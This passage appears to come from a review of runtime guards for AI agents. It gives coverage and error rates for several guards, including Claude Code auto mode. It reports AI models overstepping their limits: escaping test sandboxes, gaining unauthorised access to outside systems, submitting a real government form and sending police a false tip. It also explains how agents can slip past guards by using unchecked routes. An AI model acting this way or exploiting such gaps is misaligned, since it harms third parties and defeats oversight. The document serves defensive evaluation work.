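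In the closed-loop test, a scripted planner had to deliver a casualty record in each of 400 missions, revising its plan after each refusal by the guard. Without the guard, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the guard, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the other 60 missions, no permitted facility was within reach, so it was right to give up. A replay could not have established these outcomes, but the planner was scripted to respond sensibly to each refusal, which a language model may not do.

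They also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 12 missions per condition. Under attack, it reached the forbidden outcome in six of 12 missions without the guard and in none with it. But the guard refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 when there was one. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since the model sometimes broke rules unprompted, but they still show a drawback that the handwritten harmless runs did not.

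### Which actions reach the guard

A guard with correct rules can still fail through poor coverage, as happened with the three tools that skipped the location check. *guardscope* measures coverage by running a fixed list of 15 actions and comparing the guard's log with a record from the operating system's kernel, which includes actions that never reached the guard.

One test combined the agent program's own permission checks with a gateway, a guard between the agent and its tool servers. Together they checked all seven tool calls on the list. The other eight actions, such as writing files directly, starting processes and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a guard inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls.

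Each arrangement therefore covered 7 of the 15 actions (47%). Together they should cover 14, although the experiment did not combine them. But they would not enforce the same rules. A kernel guard can detect which file a program opens but not which tool call or user request led the program to open it, so it couldn't apply a rule about approvals.

The 47% figure applies to the test list, not to any company's workload. A gateway would cover much more of the work of an agent that acts almost entirely through tool calls, and less of the work of one that mostly runs its own scripts. The researchers tested only four of the 15 routes by which they believe an agent can act, and derived the coverage of the other 11 from the designs.

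### InfrastructureSentinel at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

*InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues) describes a guard that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) developed for agents that manage computing infrastructure. Administrators write policies in plain English, such as a limit on how many virtual machines one request may remove. A language model applies these policies to the user's request, the agent's plan, each tool call just before it runs, and the outcome.

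| Attack | Detected without a guard | Detected by a single model filter | Detected by InfrastructureSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5% | 60% | over 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2% | 25% | over 85% |
| Malicious tools | 10% | 15% | over 88% |
| Command injection | 15% | 50% | over 76% |
| Violation of a policy that depends on context | 0% | 20% | over 50% |

The false-block rate was "under 10%". The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in these figures. The weakest result is for policies that depend on context, which were a main reason for using a language model. One such policy allows bulk deletions only at weekends. Ordinary code could reliably check the date and the size of the deletion, so a model seems a poor choice for that rule.

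Kumar and colleagues tested the guard in a simulated company and on HPE's internal high-performance computers, using prototype tool servers and scenarios written by experts. They report that the results on HPE's computers were similar to those in the simulated company, but they don't give separate figures. They call the added delay marginal but don't publish a measurement. The HPE test was a pilot on real equipment and doesn't show how the guard would perform in daily use.

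### Error rates from live use

Few first-hand error rates from live operation exist. The monitors in the Ocean Observatories Initiative ran on a real platform but have no published error rates, and the company traces used to test TraceAegis came from attacks in a sandbox. The closest evidence, given below, comes from guards that judge a single agent's actions or output rather than enforce a protocol among several agents.

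Live testing can begin cautiously with a log-only trial, in which the guard records its decisions on live traffic but blocks nothing, as in TOMOYO's permissive mode. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports such a trial for a monitor that checks an agent system's output for signs of fabricated text. On its first live run, the monitor wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources as suspicious repetition. This false alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That result is encouraging, but it is compatible with false alarms on up to 13% of days, and it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication in live use.

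Trials on live traffic matter because a guard's results on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports that a guard called Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm and blocked no harmless ones, but stopped only 4 of 27 injection tasks on AgentDojo. Many of its rules checked for dangerous shell commands, whereas AgentDojo's attacks use ordinary tools for sending money or email.

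A log-only trial can also compare a new policy with the one already in force. Agreement between the two doesn't establish accuracy, because both can allow the same violation. Disagreements identify cases worth reviewing, but *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that measuring an error rate requires cases with known labels or an independent review. In that paper's load tests, at least 90% of checks took less than 100 milliseconds, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer.

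The most detailed live figures concern auto mode in the coding agent Claude Code, and they come from Anthropic, the company that sells it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A quick check flags doubtful calls, and a slower one reviews them:

| Check | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real ones |
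|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and review | 0.4% | 17% |

The review removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 examples, so its 95% interval is wide, at about 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

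In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Concordat's keyword test has a similar weakness.

A false block usually requires only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

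People may not be reliable reviewers either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so real developers may be more careful. Even so, the decline is a good reason not to send every doubtful step to a person.

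Other figures in the announcement are weaker evidence for the guard. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. In a separate test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the models resisted nearly all attacks even without the guard, when the average success rate was 0.09%.

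Customer accounts are even weaker evidence of accuracy. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, but that figure counts correct and false blocks together. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one Gusto engineer still leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure.

### Tests that reach real systems

A test with live access can cause harm before anyone knows whether the guard works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a guard that the company then added to its evaluations. When a model tries to escape the test environment, the guard blocks the tool call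 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported less severe incidents on ordinary websites and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them. One model submitted a real government form when the practice copy was unavailable. On 18 July, another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

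Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Testing a guard on past incidents is a sensible first step because it puts no real website at risk. But the incidents were already known, and the result doesn't show how many legitimate actions the tools would block or what an agent would try next.

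### Combining coverage with the missed-violation rate

A guard's missed-violation rate normally counts only the actions it checks. Let c be the share of forbidden actions that reach the guard, and m the share of those that it misses. The share of all forbidden actions that get through is then

(1 − c) + cm = 1 − c(1 − m).

A stress test of auto mode supplies real numbers. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks such as cleaning up code branches. The instructions varied in how specific they were. The published rates imply that 142 of the agent's 253 actions were dangerous and that 91 of those reached the model that judges calls. It blocked 27 and missed 64. So c is 91/142, or 64.1%, and m is 64/91, or 70.3%. The overall miss rate is

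1 − 0.641 × 0.297 = 81%.

The other 51 dangerous actions took routes that Claude Code allows without running that model, so 36% of the dangerous actions would have gone through even if the model had made no mistakes. If the model had checked every action with the same accuracy, 70% would have gone through. These rates come from tasks designed to be difficult, so they don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

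The same formula can show which improvement would help more. Suppose forbidden actions are spread evenly over the 15 in the *guardscope* test, and a guard misses 10% of those it checks:

| Change to the guard | Coverage | Missed among checked actions | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 15 | 10% | 58% |
| Halve its errors | 7 of 15 | 5% | 56% |
| Extend it to more routes | 14 of 15 | 10% | 16% |

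Extending the coverage helps far more here than halving the errors. But an attacker doesn't spread attempts evenly. If the attacker can steer the agent onto an unchecked route to the bank, c is zero for that attack, and every attempt gets past the guard.
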